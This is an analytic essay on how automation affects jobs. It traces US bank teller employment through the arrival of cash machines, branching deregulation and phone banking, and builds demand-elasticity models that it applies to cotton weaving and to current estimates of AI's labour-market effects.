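Cash machines also cannot fully explain why branches became smaller. Craig describes scanners that read cheques, bookkeeping programs that let one person do the work of many, and formulas that replaced loan officers' judgement. Radecki notes that banks were moving small-business lending from branches to regional offices. Both changes could reduce a branch's staff without affecting its tellers.

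### Did the number of tellers hold up?

The fall in urban branch staff and the slight rise in tellers nationwide can both be correct, because the two figures cover different people, places and years. The national series includes tellers in rural areas and at savings institutions. It leaves out other branch staff, and tellers may have become a larger share of branch staff as other work moved elsewhere. Bessen built his version of the series from census samples. He added up the hours that tellers worked and divided by 2,080, the hours in a full-time year, so two half-time tellers count as one.

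The choice of years matters even more. In a public talk, *Why are there still so many jobs?*, Autor used 1970 as the starting point and said the number of tellers had roughly doubled, from 250,000 to 500,000. By his figure of 500,000 for 1980, nearly all of that increase came in the 1970s, when there were few cash machines. He also said that 100,000 of the jobs dated from after 2000, so the total in 2000 must have been between 400,000 and 450,000, lower than in 1980.

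| | Approximate number of tellers |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 250,000 |
| 1980 | 500,000 |
| 2000 (implied) | 400,000–450,000 |
| 2010 | 550,000 |

The number of tellers therefore fell and then recovered between 1980 and 2010, ending slightly higher than it began. This fits Bessen's description of bank employment as a whole, which surged until the early 1980s, shrank through the 1990s and then grew again. He estimates that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2.0% a year after 2000. A researcher looking at the record in 2000 would have found fewer tellers than 20 years earlier and might well have concluded that cash machines were replacing them.

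Other sources give different totals. Lewis (2026), in *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, gives just under 300,000 tellers in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010. Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, far below Autor's total. Part-time work must explain some of the gap, and differences between surveys may explain the rest. None of these sources shows a collapse in teller numbers before 2010, which is good evidence that there wasn't one. The evidence for a rise is weaker because it depends on the years chosen. Autor points out that tellers' share of all US jobs fell regardless, because total employment grew faster.

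### Did the machines cause the growth in branches?

Bessen's mechanism makes sense, because if a branch costs less to run, some locations that would have lost money become profitable. But banks also opened branches for other reasons, most obviously because the law increasingly allowed them to.

For much of the twentieth century, many states limited where banks could open branches, and some allowed each bank only one office. According to Jayaratne and Strahan's *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, only 14 states allowed statewide branching in 1975, and all but three did by 1990. The federal Riegle–Neal Act of 1994 then removed most barriers to branching across state lines. Taylor and Autor both add these changes to Bessen's explanation.

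The timing fits deregulation better than cash machines as an explanation, at least until 1995. The transaction figures in the table come from Craig, and the office counts come from Avery and colleagues.

| | 1975 | 1985 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-machine transactions a year | under 10 million | 3.5 billion | 10 billion |
| Commercial-bank offices | 43,482 | 56,020 | 59,895 |
| Savings-association offices | 15,429 | 25,141 | 16,161 |
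| All offices | 58,911 | 81,161 | 76,056 |

Commercial banks increased their number of offices by 29% in the first decade and 7% in the second, when use of the machines nearly tripled. The total number of offices fell in that second decade. Part of the early growth came from federal limits on interest rather than from machines or branching laws. Until the mid-1980s, federal rules capped the interest that banks could pay on savings, so they competed for deposits by offering convenient offices.

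A comparison between states is more informative. Avery and colleagues grouped states by how their branching laws had changed. In states such as Texas and Florida, which severely limited branching in 1975 but had no limits by 1992, offices grew by 59% between 1975 and 1995, compared with 29% nationally. In states such as California, which had allowed statewide branching all along, offices *per person* fell. Banks in both groups could buy cash machines, so if the machines had been the main reason for opening branches, offices per person should have risen in California as well. Avery and colleagues caution, however, that the effect of the branching laws is hard to separate from other changes of the period.

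Oberfield, Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues (2024) found in *Banks in Space* that large banks expanded rapidly after deregulation, mostly by adding branches in places where they had not operated before. The FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits, also attributes some of the increase in offices to looser branching laws (*Branch Banking Remains Prevalent Despite the Growth of Online and Mobile Banking*).

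Hannan and Hanweck tried to separate several causes of growth in bank branches, using data from more than 2,000 local markets from 1988 to 2004. They compared each market with itself over time and controlled for changes common to all markets in a given year. In urban markets, a 10% larger population was associated with about 7% more branches, and 10% higher income per person with about 6% more. Permission to branch throughout the state was associated with about 10% more. The number of branches also grew faster where traffic congestion grew faster, presumably because customers wanted a bank closer by.

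This method cannot measure the effect of cash machines, because it removes their nationwide spread along with everything else that changed everywhere. But the estimates allow a rough check. The US population grew by 21% between 1988 and 2005, and real disposable income by nearly 66%, or about 37% per person. If urban markets grew at the same rates, the estimates imply that branches should have increased by a factor of

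1.21^0.7 × 1.37^0.6 = 1.38,

even without any change in the law. The actual increase, counting savings associations, was 13%. Something must have been holding the number of branches down. Mergers and lower interest rates may have contributed, and so may cash machines, since customers who could get cash elsewhere had less need of a branch. In 1995, 31% of the machines stood away from bank offices, where, as Avery and colleagues put it, they served as substitutes for them.

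The check is crude because it applies differences between markets to the growth of a whole country. In Bessen's favour, markets where the number of branches grew unusually fast also had unusually large falls in staff per branch, as one would expect if banks opened more branches because they could run them with fewer people. Hannan and Hanweck suggest this explanation, but also another, that new branches were smaller than old ones, as those in supermarkets were. They do not claim to have shown that either change caused the other.

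Cash machines and the change in the law may also have reinforced each other's effects. A bank that gains the right to open branches across a state will open more of them if cash machines make each one cheaper to run. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to compare places with similar laws and similar growth where the machines arrived at different times. None of these studies makes that comparison, so it is plausible but unproven that cash machines caused the growth in branches, and their effect could have been large, small or even negative.

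### What happened to the tellers themselves

The total number of jobs can hold steady while many of the people in them change. Craig used a household survey to find out what had become of people who had worked mainly in banking the year before. On average between 1988 and 1996, 78% were still in banking, 13.5% had jobs in other industries, 6% had left the labour force and about 2% were unemployed. So more than a fifth of the workforce left banking each year, while the number of bank jobs fell by only about 1% a year.

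So many people left that a bank could reduce its tellers by not replacing them, without dismissing anyone. But more than half of the unemployed bank workers had been out of work for at least 26 weeks, so a small group bore much of the hardship. Craig's figures cover all bank staff, from tellers to managers, and do not show who left by choice or what people earned in their next jobs.

The tellers who stayed had to learn a different job. American Banker's *Tellers Are Moving Out of Their Cage* describes banks that had dropped the word "teller". Bank of Boston called them service associates. KeyCorp called them branch associates and set up a sales training and mentoring programme for all of them. One consultant told the newspaper that tellers needed to be a source of business. Autor writes that a teller who can count money but cannot build relationships with customers is unlikely to do well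 at a modern bank.

Lewis mentions some evidence that banks were hiring more tellers with college degrees and paying higher wages, but higher average pay would not prove that existing tellers gained. If graduates replaced people without degrees, average pay could rise while the people they replaced were worse off. Checking this would require records that follow individual tellers from before the machines arrived. Without such records, the claim that tellers were not harmed has little support, and it was probably false for some of them.

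### What a forecaster in 1985 would have needed to know

In 1985, someone could have used the standard exposure formula to estimate how many tellers a city would lose just by counting its tellers and judging, correctly, that machines could do most of their tasks.

Suppose two metropolitan areas each have 1,000 tellers, and banks in both cut the number of tellers per branch by 35%. One area is in a state that abolishes its limits on branching, and its number of branches grows by 59%. The other is in a state that had no such limits, and its number of branches grows by 10%.

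| | Tellers in 1985 | Change per branch | Change in branches | Tellers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State abolishes its limits | 1,000 | × 0.65 | × 1.59 | about 1,030 |
| State had no limits | 1,000 | × 0.65 | × 1.10 | about 715 |

The example is invented, but the 59% is the average for states that went from severe limits to none. The difference between the two cities comes entirely from state law, not from what a cash machine can do. The forecaster would also have had to guess when the law would change. Illinois removed its last limits only in the 1990s, and the number of banking offices there rose by about 66% between 1994 and 2006, according to Hannan and Hanweck. Iowa still had severe limits in 1992.

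The location of the new branches would have mattered too. Avery and colleagues found that the suburbs' share of all offices rose from 35.8% to 39.0% between 1975 and 1995, while the central cities' share fell from 35.6% to 33.6%. The areas with the fastest population growth gained most. Within urban areas, banks opened new offices mainly in middle- and upper-income neighbourhoods, according to American Banker's summary of the same study, *Income, Branches Tied Closely in Urban Areas*. Large banks that expanded after deregulation went to the densest markets first and to more marginal ones later, according to Oberfield and colleagues.

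When bank jobs moved from the centre to the suburbs, the city proper lost them but the metropolitan area did not, so only a forecast for the city needed to account for the move. The move also affected tellers who lived in poor neighbourhoods and had no car. Some work left the metropolitan area. Radecki expected banks to replace some branch staff with telephone centres in places with lower costs than New York, so a bank's total employment could hold steady while the city lost jobs.

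The forecaster would also have needed to foresee the failure of more than 1,100 savings associations between 1984 and 1994, which hurt cities that relied on them. They would have needed to know whether banks would turn their tellers into sales staff or do without them. Many of these things depended on decisions that legislators, regulators and bank managers had not yet made. Even a forecast that got all of them right would have needed an end date, because the number of tellers fell steeply after 2010.

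## Bank tellers since 2010: phone banking and branch closures

The number of bank tellers in the United States fell 39%, from 560,000 in 2010 to 339,200 in 2025. These figures come from the 2012 and August 2026 editions of *Tellers*, a page in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of occupations. The bureau expects the number to fall another 13% by 2035, to 294,500.

The number of branches has fallen more slowly. The FDIC counted more than 76,000 bank and savings offices in June 2025, compared with more than 86,000 in June 2019, according to regreport.info's *Agency updates, with mid-year numbers, annual summary of deposits* (2019). That is a drop of about 12% in six years. The total is now about what it was in 1995, but there are 38% fewer tellers than the 545,000 employed then. The comparison is rough, because some tellers work at credit unions, which the office counts exclude.

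### Why published counts disagree

Oks counts only full-time tellers and reports that their number fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022, well below the official figures. About 27% of tellers worked part time in 2010, according to the bureau. Removing them from the official count leaves roughly 409,000, so part-time work explains about two-thirds of the gap for that year. The rest probably comes from the type of survey. The official count relies mainly on employers' reports, while Oks's figures look like those of a household survey, in which people describe their own jobs. A bank may list an employee as a teller even if she tells an interviewer that she is a banker.

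Some counts differ on whether the number of tellers rose or fell. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) gives 472,000 tellers in 2018, which it calls an increase of more than 10% since 2000. But *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (Alpert and Auyer, 2003) gives an official count of 555,000 for 2000, which would make the change a fall of 15%. Brookings presumably took its 2000 figure from a different survey. American Banker reported a bankers' association count of 443,000 tellers at the end of 1995, down 12% in a decade, while the official count rose by about 10% between 1984 and 1995. The association may have left out savings institutions or credit unions.

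The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports a decline of nearly 30% since 2010, which is smaller than the official decline. Its current total, just over 340,000, matches the official one, so its 2010 figure must be lower.

The official series is the best one to follow because it includes part-time workers, goes back to the 1980s, and can be used to check the government's own projections. The bureau has changed its definitions and methods, so small differences between distant dates mean little. Of the years quoted here, the number of tellers was highest in 2006, at 608,000, so the decline had probably begun before 2010.

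### Oks's argument about the phone

Oks attributes the decline mainly to the iPhone and later smartphones. When cash machines took over some of a teller's tasks, customers still came to the branch, so banks could use the time saved for selling. With a banking app, a customer can check a balance, move money or deposit a cheque from home. As visits fell, staffing the counter became less valuable, even for sales work.

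Oks reports that the number of commercial-bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30%. Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025. Its total staff fell from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018, though these totals include many people who never worked in a branch. According to Brookings, a 2003 act of Congress known as Check 21 helped make it possible to deposit cheques by phone.

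Cash machines and phone banking differ less sharply than Oks suggests, because the many cash machines away from bank offices also replaced branch visits.

Branch closures also account for only part of the fall in tellers. The US population grew by about 11% between 2009 and 2025, so a fall of nearly 30% in branches per person means about 22% fewer branches. If tellers fell by 39%, the number per branch must have fallen by about 22% as well:

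0.78 × 0.78 ≈ 0.61.

By this rough calculation, about half of the decline came from branch closures and half from fewer tellers in the branches that stayed open. Phone banking could have caused both, since a branch with fewer visitors needs fewer staff. But the bureau also expects better cash machines, which can issue debit cards or detect counterfeit notes, to reduce the number of tellers per branch. Some of the decline may be only a change of job title, as banks had been replacing the word "teller" since the 1990s.

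Based on this history, Oks expects AI to displace few workers while companies fit it into jobs designed for people, but many more once they organise whole firms around it.

### Other explanations for the decline

Customers could bank online well before they had smartphones. A reader's comment under Oks's article cites a 2005 Pew survey in which 44% used online banking (probably 44% of internet users, though the reader writes "Americans"). The official number of tellers nevertheless rose from 555,000 in 2000 to 608,000 in 2006. Either banking on a home computer replaced few visits, or the opening of new branches outweighed its effect. Phones made online banking much more convenient, but phone banking also relied on banks' existing systems and customers' existing habits. National totals can't separate the phone's effect on the later decline in tellers from the effect of those earlier systems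 and habits.

Oks rules out the 2008 financial crisis as the cause because there were about as many tellers in 2010 as in 2007. But in the official series, the number of tellers fell by 8% between 2006 and 2010, when phone banking was still new (the first banking apps appeared in 2008). *Bank branch trends for 2026 (2nd quarter)*, from the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, which campaigns for fair access to banking, also dates the end of seven years of branch growth to the recession. Banks may simply have built too many branches. The bureau remarked in 2012 that certain areas had "an abundance of banks". The crisis may well have started the decline, but it is unlikely to be why the number of tellers was still falling fifteen years later.

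Mergers are another possible cause, because a bank that buys a neighbouring competitor often ends up with two branches where it needs one. Morisi (1996), in *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology*, described a wave of failures and mergers after interest rates were deregulated in 1980, and said the industry managed growing assets with fewer workers. Yet the official number of tellers rose slightly during that wave, so mergers alone were evidently not enough to reduce it. They may cut more jobs now that a bank can close a branch and keep its customers.

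The pandemic clearly sped up the loss of teller jobs. Oks's series shows a slight recovery at the end of the 2010s and then a collapse. If the Brookings figure for 2018 comes from the official series, as seems likely, the country lost about 11,000 teller jobs a year between 2010 and 2018 and about 19,000 a year from then until 2025. By those figures, though, 40% of the loss came before the pandemic.

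Phone banking is therefore the best single explanation for such a long decline, but the evidence that it was the main cause is weak. A stronger test would compare places that had similar incomes and numbers of branches but got fast mobile coverage at different times. If Oks is right, branches should have closed earlier in the places that got coverage earlier.

### Where branches closed

Oks reports that most of the fall in branches per person happened in wealthier areas, where people took up digital banking first. This fits his argument, but where banks had built their branches may also explain it. In earlier decades, they had opened new offices mainly in middle- and upper-income neighbourhoods, so these areas probably had more branches close together and more that a bank could spare.

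Rural areas had fewer bank branches to begin with, and fewer alternatives when those branches closed. Lewis notes that rural areas are less likely to have the reliable broadband that phone banking needs, and that the nearest bank is on average 12.2 miles from the centre of a Native American reservation. A small town with one branch either keeps its tellers or loses all of them, so a percentage decline is little help in predicting what will happen there.

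Some metropolitan areas are now gaining branches. According to NCRC, banks opened 261 branches and closed 248 in the second quarter of 2026, a net gain of 13. It was the third quarter in a row with a net gain, the first such run since 2009. Three of the country's eight regions were adding branches (the Southeast, the Southwest and the Rocky Mountain states), and NCRC found that banks were expanding in fast-growing metropolitan areas. At four or five tellers per branch, however, the closures would have affected roughly 1,000 to 1,200 jobs, many of them far from the new branches.

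Teller losses could differ widely between cities, even though phones work the same way in each. Suppose, based on the rough figures above, that tellers per branch fell by 22% everywhere between 2010 and 2025. A city that kept all its branches would have lost 22% of its tellers. A city that lost 40% of its branches, the same share as Bank of America closed nationally, would have lost 53%. A city would have needed 28% more branches to keep all its tellers. The national decline of 39% would have been a badly wrong estimate for all three cities.

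A city can also lose tellers while its branches stay open. Some banks have installed video kiosks, which are cash machines with a webcam that connects the customer to a teller elsewhere. Lewis says this moves the job rather than eliminating it, and the bureau expects the kiosks to let each teller serve more customers from one location. The city with the kiosks loses jobs, while the city where the remote tellers work may gain some. In 1997, Radecki expected much the same of telephone centres.

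As in the 1990s, few of these losses need to involve dismissals. The bureau expects about 26,800 openings for tellers each year until 2035, all to replace people who leave. Together with the projected decline of about 4,500 jobs a year, this implies that some 31,000 tellers will leave annually, so banks can shrink the occupation by leaving one vacancy in seven unfilled. The losses then fall largely on people who would have taken those jobs. The Burning Glass Institute reports that job postings for tellers have dropped by almost two-thirds.

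The median teller's pay rose from 71% of the median for all US workers in 2010 to 84% in 2025. The combination of fewer jobs and higher pay fits Autor and Thompson's account of what happens when an occupation loses its easier tasks. But the entry requirements for tellers have not risen, so a general rise in pay for low-paid work may be a better explanation.

### What official forecasters expected

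The bureau has published projections for tellers since well before phone banking, and anyone can now compare them with its later counts.

| Period | Tellers at the start | Projected at the end | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1995 | 497,000 | 522,000 | 545,000 |
| 1988–2000 | 522,000 | 546,000 | 555,000 |
| 1996–2006 | 545,000 | 550,000 | 608,000 |
| 2006–2016 | 608,000 | 689,000 | about 500,000 |
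| 2010–2020 | 560,000 | 567,300 | 472,000 by 2018 |

The first three projections were too low. The official count of tellers rose by more than 10% in the decade after Craig asked, in 1997, where all the tellers had gone. The next two projections were much too high. The one for 2016 was more than a third above the actual number and showed a rise when the number of tellers fell.

The most accurate projection in the table, the one for 2000, was partly luck. The bureau projects employment in each industry, then multiplies it by the share of that industry's jobs it expects each occupation to hold. Alpert and Auyer recalculated the 2000 projection, correcting one of these inputs at a time. The projection for tellers would have been off by 18.3% with the true industry totals and by 15.2% with the true occupational shares. The published projection was off by only 1.6% because the two errors nearly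 cancelled out.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* for 2006–16 noted that electronic banking was spreading rapidly and would reduce the need for tellers "in the long run". The bureau still projected growth in teller employment because banks were opening branches in supermarkets and shopping malls and keeping them open longer. In 2012 it also named mobile banking and expected branch growth to slow, but still projected a 1% increase in teller employment. It misjudged how soon and how much the technology would affect teller jobs.

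By 2017 the bureau was projecting that the number of tellers would fall about 8% by 2026. According to Bankrate (2019), it fell slightly more than that within a year. Employment forecasts can also be too low. The bureau expected machine operators and labourers to account for 1% of all job growth between 1988 and 2000, but they accounted for 8.9%, mainly because it had overestimated the effects of automation.

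The bureau currently projects that teller jobs will fall 13% by 2035, or about 1.4% a year, less than half the average rate of decline since 2010. That is possible if the number of branches keeps growing, but the bureau's record with this occupation justifies a wide margin of error.

### A rise or a fall, depending on the years

In the official series, the number of tellers rose by 22% between 1984 and 2006, then fell by 44% between 2006 and 2025. A study of cash machines would therefore have found teller jobs growing if it ended in 2006 and shrinking if it ended in 2025, even though the machines were widespread in both years.

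The starting year matters just as much. Vice President Vance claimed that the United States has more tellers today than when the cash machine was created, and Oks replied that it has far fewer. By the official count, Vance is probably right if the comparison starts in 1970, when there were fewer than 300,000 tellers, but he is wrong if it starts in 1980.

Even with a perfect description of a future banking app, a researcher in 2006 could not have predicted what would happen to tellers by scoring their tasks one at a time. The bureau lists eight typical duties for a teller, and an app can do about half of them, such as accepting cheques, answering questions about an account and ordering bank cards. An app cannot count the cash in a drawer at the start and end of a shift, so the researcher would have concluded that this task still needed a teller, but closing a branch eliminates the task altogether.

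## When a cheaper service needs more workers and when it needs fewer

Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, and their effect on tellers' jobs depended partly on how many more branches banks opened as a result. When automation makes any service cheaper to provide, each unit takes less labour, but customers buy more units if the price falls. Economists measure this response with the *demand elasticity*, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%.

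### The condition for job growth

Employment is the labour needed per unit of output multiplied by the number of units sold. Suppose automation cuts labour per unit by a small share a, and labour makes up a share s of the cost of a unit. The cost falls by a × s, because only the labour part gets cheaper. If the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, the price also falls by a × s. With a demand elasticity of e, sales rise by e × a × s. Employment is then

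(1 − a) × (1 + e × a × s)

times its old level. Multiplying this out and ignoring the term in a², which is tiny when a is small, gives

change in employment ≈ a × (e × s − 1).

Jobs therefore grow only if e × s is greater than 1.

For example, suppose software cuts labour per unit by 10% in a business where labour is half of the cost. The price falls by 5%. If the elasticity is 2, sales rise by 10%, which roughly makes up for the labour saved. Employment rises by about 5% if the elasticity is 3, and falls by about 5% if it is 1.

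A simpler rule is that jobs grow if the elasticity is greater than 1. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives it by treating labour as the only cost, so that s = 1 and the price is w/A, where w is the wage and A is output per worker. Imas gives the same threshold, using the example of a factory where ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each can then make ten and customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs. The simpler rule is too optimistic for businesses with large costs besides labour. In the software example, an elasticity of 1.5 would mean job growth under this rule, but employment would fall by 2.5%.

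The condition is even harder to meet for a single occupation, because s then includes only that occupation's pay. Most of an insurance premium goes on paying claims, so claims clerks' pay might be a tenth of the cost of a policy. In that case, software that saves the clerks time would add jobs for clerks only if the elasticity were above 10. The insurer's other staff would gain from any increase in sales, because the software saves none of their time.

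*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reduced demand for workers in exposed occupations, but that higher productivity raised demand for labour at the firms adopting it, so the overall effect on employment was modest. In a 2016 article on computers, Bessen estimated that an average level of computer use in an occupation was associated with 1.7% faster job growth a year. Computer use by other occupations in the same industry offset most of this, leaving a net 0.45% a year. For instance, graphic designers with computers took over the work of typesetters.

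### Profits, software costs and wages

A firm may keep part of the saving as profit. If it passes on only a share t, the change in employment is about a × (e × s × t − 1). When t is one half, the elasticity needed to keep employment steady in the software example doubles from 2 to 4. If the firm keeps the whole saving, the price doesn't fall and employment drops by the full 10%.

There is little direct evidence on how much of the savings from AI firms pass on to customers. In *AI, Output, and Employment*, Johnston and Makridis used records covering nearly all US employers and found that one standard deviation more exposure to AI raised output by 7%. Employment rose by 4% where AI probably needs a person to work with it, but there was no such rise where AI can do the tasks alone. According to ProMarket, they also found that most of the extra revenue went to profits. Firms may have kept much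 of the saving, but profits could also have risen because firms sold more at the same margin.

The software also costs money. If it adds 1% to the cost of a unit, the price in the example falls by 4% instead of 5%, and the elasticity must exceed 2.5.

Wages may change too. If pay rises by a share g, the change in employment is about a × (e × s − 1) − e × s × g. With an elasticity of 3, a 3.3% rise in wages cancels the 5% gain in jobs, while a 3.3% fall doubles it to 10%. Inventory clerks' pay, for instance, fell after computers took over their more expert tasks.

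### Cotton weaving

Cotton weaving is the best-known example of job growth under heavy automation. According to Bessen, power looms automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs increased. Competition led manufacturers to pass on the savings as lower prices, and people bought far more cloth.

If weaving a yard of cloth takes 2% as much labour, output has to grow fiftyfold to employ the same number of weavers. It probably grew by more than that. Bessen reports that US consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold over the century, while output per worker in cotton textiles as a whole rose nearly thirtyfold. If production grew in line with consumption, the industry needed about three times as much labour by the end of the century, and weaving needed about twice as much.

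Lower prices don't explain all of this growth, because population and income were growing too. In an earlier study of the industry, *More Machines or Better Machines?*, Bessen (2008) concluded that much of the labour saving came from weavers' new knowledge and skills rather than from inventions.

The example also leaves out many of the people who lost work, because a count of factory jobs excludes people who wove by hand at home. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) write that a smaller number of power-loom workers displaced several hundred thousand skilled artisan weavers within a few decades of the early Industrial Revolution. The new workers earned less and worked in dangerous conditions. Bessen himself writes that factory wages stagnated for decades and that weavers' pay rose sharply only in the late nineteenth century. So the growth in factory weaving is good evidence that demand can outpace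 automation, but it doesn't show that the original weavers benefited.

### Why employment rose and then fell

Cotton textiles, steelmaking and carmaking all added jobs for decades while productivity rose quickly, but employment in textiles and steel later fell. US mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Steelmaking went from more than 500,000 to 100,000 over the same period. Bessen attributes the reversal mainly to a fall in the elasticity of demand.

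In his model, people have many possible uses for a product and value some more than others. A first set of clothes is worth buying even when cloth is expensive, but curtains are worth buying only when it is cheap. A customer buys cloth for every use worth more than its price. When the price is high, a cut makes many more uses worth buying for. When the price is already low, the customer is already buying cloth for most uses, and demand is close to *saturation*, the point at which a lower price hardly increases sales.

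An invented example shows how this makes employment rise and then fall. Suppose there are uses for 100 yards of cloth, with values spread evenly between $0 and $10 a yard. Weavers earn $1 an hour and labour is the only cost, so a yard that takes eight hours to make costs $8. The elasticity at a price p is p/(10 − p).

| Price per yard | Yards bought | Elasticity | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
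| $8 | 20 | 4 | 160 |
| $5 | 50 | 1 | 250 |
| $2 | 80 | 0.25 | 160 |
| $1 | 90 | 0.11 | 90 |

Better looms increase the amount of work until the price falls to $5, after which each improvement reduces it. Bessen proves that the elasticity also falls from above 1 to below 1 as the price drops if the values follow any of several other common distributions, including the normal and the lognormal.

He fitted the lognormal version to the quantity of cloth, steel and cars bought per person. The years in brackets are the first and last years of the data.

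| | Innovation that sped up growth | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | Power loom, 1814 | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | Bessemer process, 1856 | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | Ford's assembly line, 1913 | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen calls these elasticities very rough. The model accounts for at least 98.2% of the variation in demand per person in each industry. To estimate employment, he combined the fitted demand with actual figures for population, imports, productivity and hours worked. The estimates follow actual employment closely for long periods but miss the falls during the Great Depression and the extra carmaking jobs of the Second World War. They are also too high for steel after 1982 and textiles after 1995, when foreign competitors took more of the work.

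The close fit is weaker evidence that the model can forecast. Demand and prices both changed enormously over these periods, and a flexible curve can follow long trends closely even if part of the explanation is wrong. Bessen also fitted the curve to the whole history. A stronger test would be to fit it using only the data up to, say, 1900 and check whether the model predicted when textile employment would peak.

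### Why past elasticities may not apply to AI

Estimating elasticity usually requires a record of how much people bought at different prices, which doesn't yet exist for a service that AI is only beginning to make cheaper. An estimate from the recent past may also be too high, because demand approaches saturation as the price falls. Bessen limits his analysis of AI to the next ten or twenty years partly for this reason.

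Rising incomes can also increase demand for some services. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that richer households may not want more cars or fridges but are likely to want more health care. Employment in health care could therefore grow even if lower prices had little effect on demand.

A new product can also replace the old service. Bessen's model assumes no close substitute exists, or at least none whose price changes much. The car eliminated carriage makers' jobs, and no plausible improvement in making carriages would have saved them. Phone banking similarly replaced many branch visits. If a tenth of customers leave for a new product, the 5% gain in the earlier example becomes a loss of about 5%.

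AI might do this to some software companies by letting customers write their own programs. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites evidence that demand for easily automated freelance work has weakened relative to demand for work that requires manual skills. But it notes that the automatable work may have disappeared, changed or gone to other suppliers without any customer building a replacement.

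Finally, demand can't protect jobs if machines do all of the work. Bessen found that only one of about 270 occupations in the 1950 census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. He expected AI to automate mostly parts of jobs, not whole jobs, for another decade or two because it still failed badly at many human tasks. That reason is much weaker now that AI agents can complete long pieces of work on their own, and sixty years of mostly partial automation is weak evidence about the effects of a technology that could take over whole jobs.

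### Estimates for work exposed to AI

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a report from OpenAI, has the broadest recent set of elasticities, covering more than 900 occupations. Richmond had GPT-5.4 estimate how much more of each occupation's output customers would want within two to three years if it became 10% cheaper. The estimated elasticities are about 0.8 for home health aides, 0.7 for childcare workers and between 0.3 and 0.45 for teachers. Those for software developers and graphic designers are among the highest, on a scale that ends at 1.8.

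If labour is half of the cost, even 1.8 is too low for employment to grow; labour would have to be more than 56%. Richmond nevertheless puts 12% of jobs in a group that could grow with AI. That is possible if labour's share is high enough, or if AI increases demand in other ways, such as by improving quality or shortening waits.

Richmond describes elasticity as the least directly observed part of the framework. A published estimate for teachers in Wisconsin is 0.72, well above the report's range, though the report treats it as broadly consistent with its own estimate. Unemployment figures don't yet support the categories either. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 0.3 percentage points both in the jobs that Richmond thinks could grow and in those at high risk of automation. It rose by 0.6 points in the jobs where the framework predicts less immediate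 change.

Evidence from employers is also a reason for caution about software developers. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38% of US programmers. The firms had scheduled reviews of their GitHub contracts before Copilot existed, and were more likely to adopt it when a review came up, so Raymond and Dillon could compare firms with earlier and later reviews.

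At firms that adopted because of a review, adoption had cut quarterly hiring of technical workers by 29% after a year, from about 55 people to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. The researchers found no increase in departures and no change in total technical staff.

These results include both the labour saved and any growth in output, so any growth was too small to maintain hiring in the first year. Elasticity could still be high over a longer period, since firms need time to develop and sell new software. The results also don't show what happened to the whole market. Raymond and Dillon point out that rejected applicants may find work at other firms, and that an adopting firm may grow by taking customers from competitors.

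*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates AI workers entering a labour market. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity was 1.5, but by only 0.7 points when it was 4 and 0.3 points when it was 8, although AI ended up doing about a third of the work in each case. In this model, job losses nearly vanish only at elasticities more than twice the highest on Richmond's scale.

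### How a small error reverses the answer

Studies of AI's effect on productivity mostly measure a, the labour saved. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), workers in experiments at real workplaces are usually 15–30% more productive on tasks when they use AI. But as long as the saving is small, a affects only the size of the predicted change in employment. Whether employment rises or falls depends on e × s, which forecasters usually know much less about.

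Suppose 100,000 people in a metropolitan area work in a service where AI cuts labour per unit by 10%. A forecaster believes the price elasticity of demand is 1.8 and labour is 60% of the cost, but either number could be slightly too high.

| Elasticity | Labour's share of cost | e × s | Predicted change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 60% | 1.08 | +800 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.90 | −1,000 |
| 1.8 | 50% | 0.90 | −1,000 |
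| 1.5 | 50% | 0.75 | −2,500 |

The predicted gain becomes a loss if the elasticity is 1.5 instead of 1.8, or if labour's share of the cost is 50% instead of 60%. The calculation also assumes that the extra sales go to local firms and not to firms in another city. Predicted losses are more reliable when the elasticity is well below 1, because labour can't be more than 100% of the cost, so an error in its share can't turn such a loss into a gain.

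Even correct values for e and s can give the wrong answer if automation goes further than expected. For a large saving, the calculation has to account for the full fall in price. With a constant elasticity, employment becomes (1 − a) × (1 − a × s)^(−e) times its old level. If AI cuts labour per unit by 50% instead of 10%, an elasticity of 1.8 and an initial labour share of 60% give a loss of about 5,000 jobs. After that cut, labour makes up only 43% of the cost, because rent, equipment and materials cost as much as before. Further savings on labour therefore lower the price by less.

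## How job losses and gains spread within a city and beyond it

When a service gets cheaper and customers buy more of it, the extra work may go to another city. Suppose an insurer has offices in two cities, with 1,000 claims clerks in each. New software cuts the labour needed per claim by 20%, and lower premiums attract enough new customers to raise the number of claims by 25%. The insurer still needs 2,000 clerks, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. But if it sends all the extra claims to the second office, the first needs only 800 clerks and the second needs 1,200. A forecast of no change in jobs would be right for the company as a whole but wrong by 200 jobs in each city.

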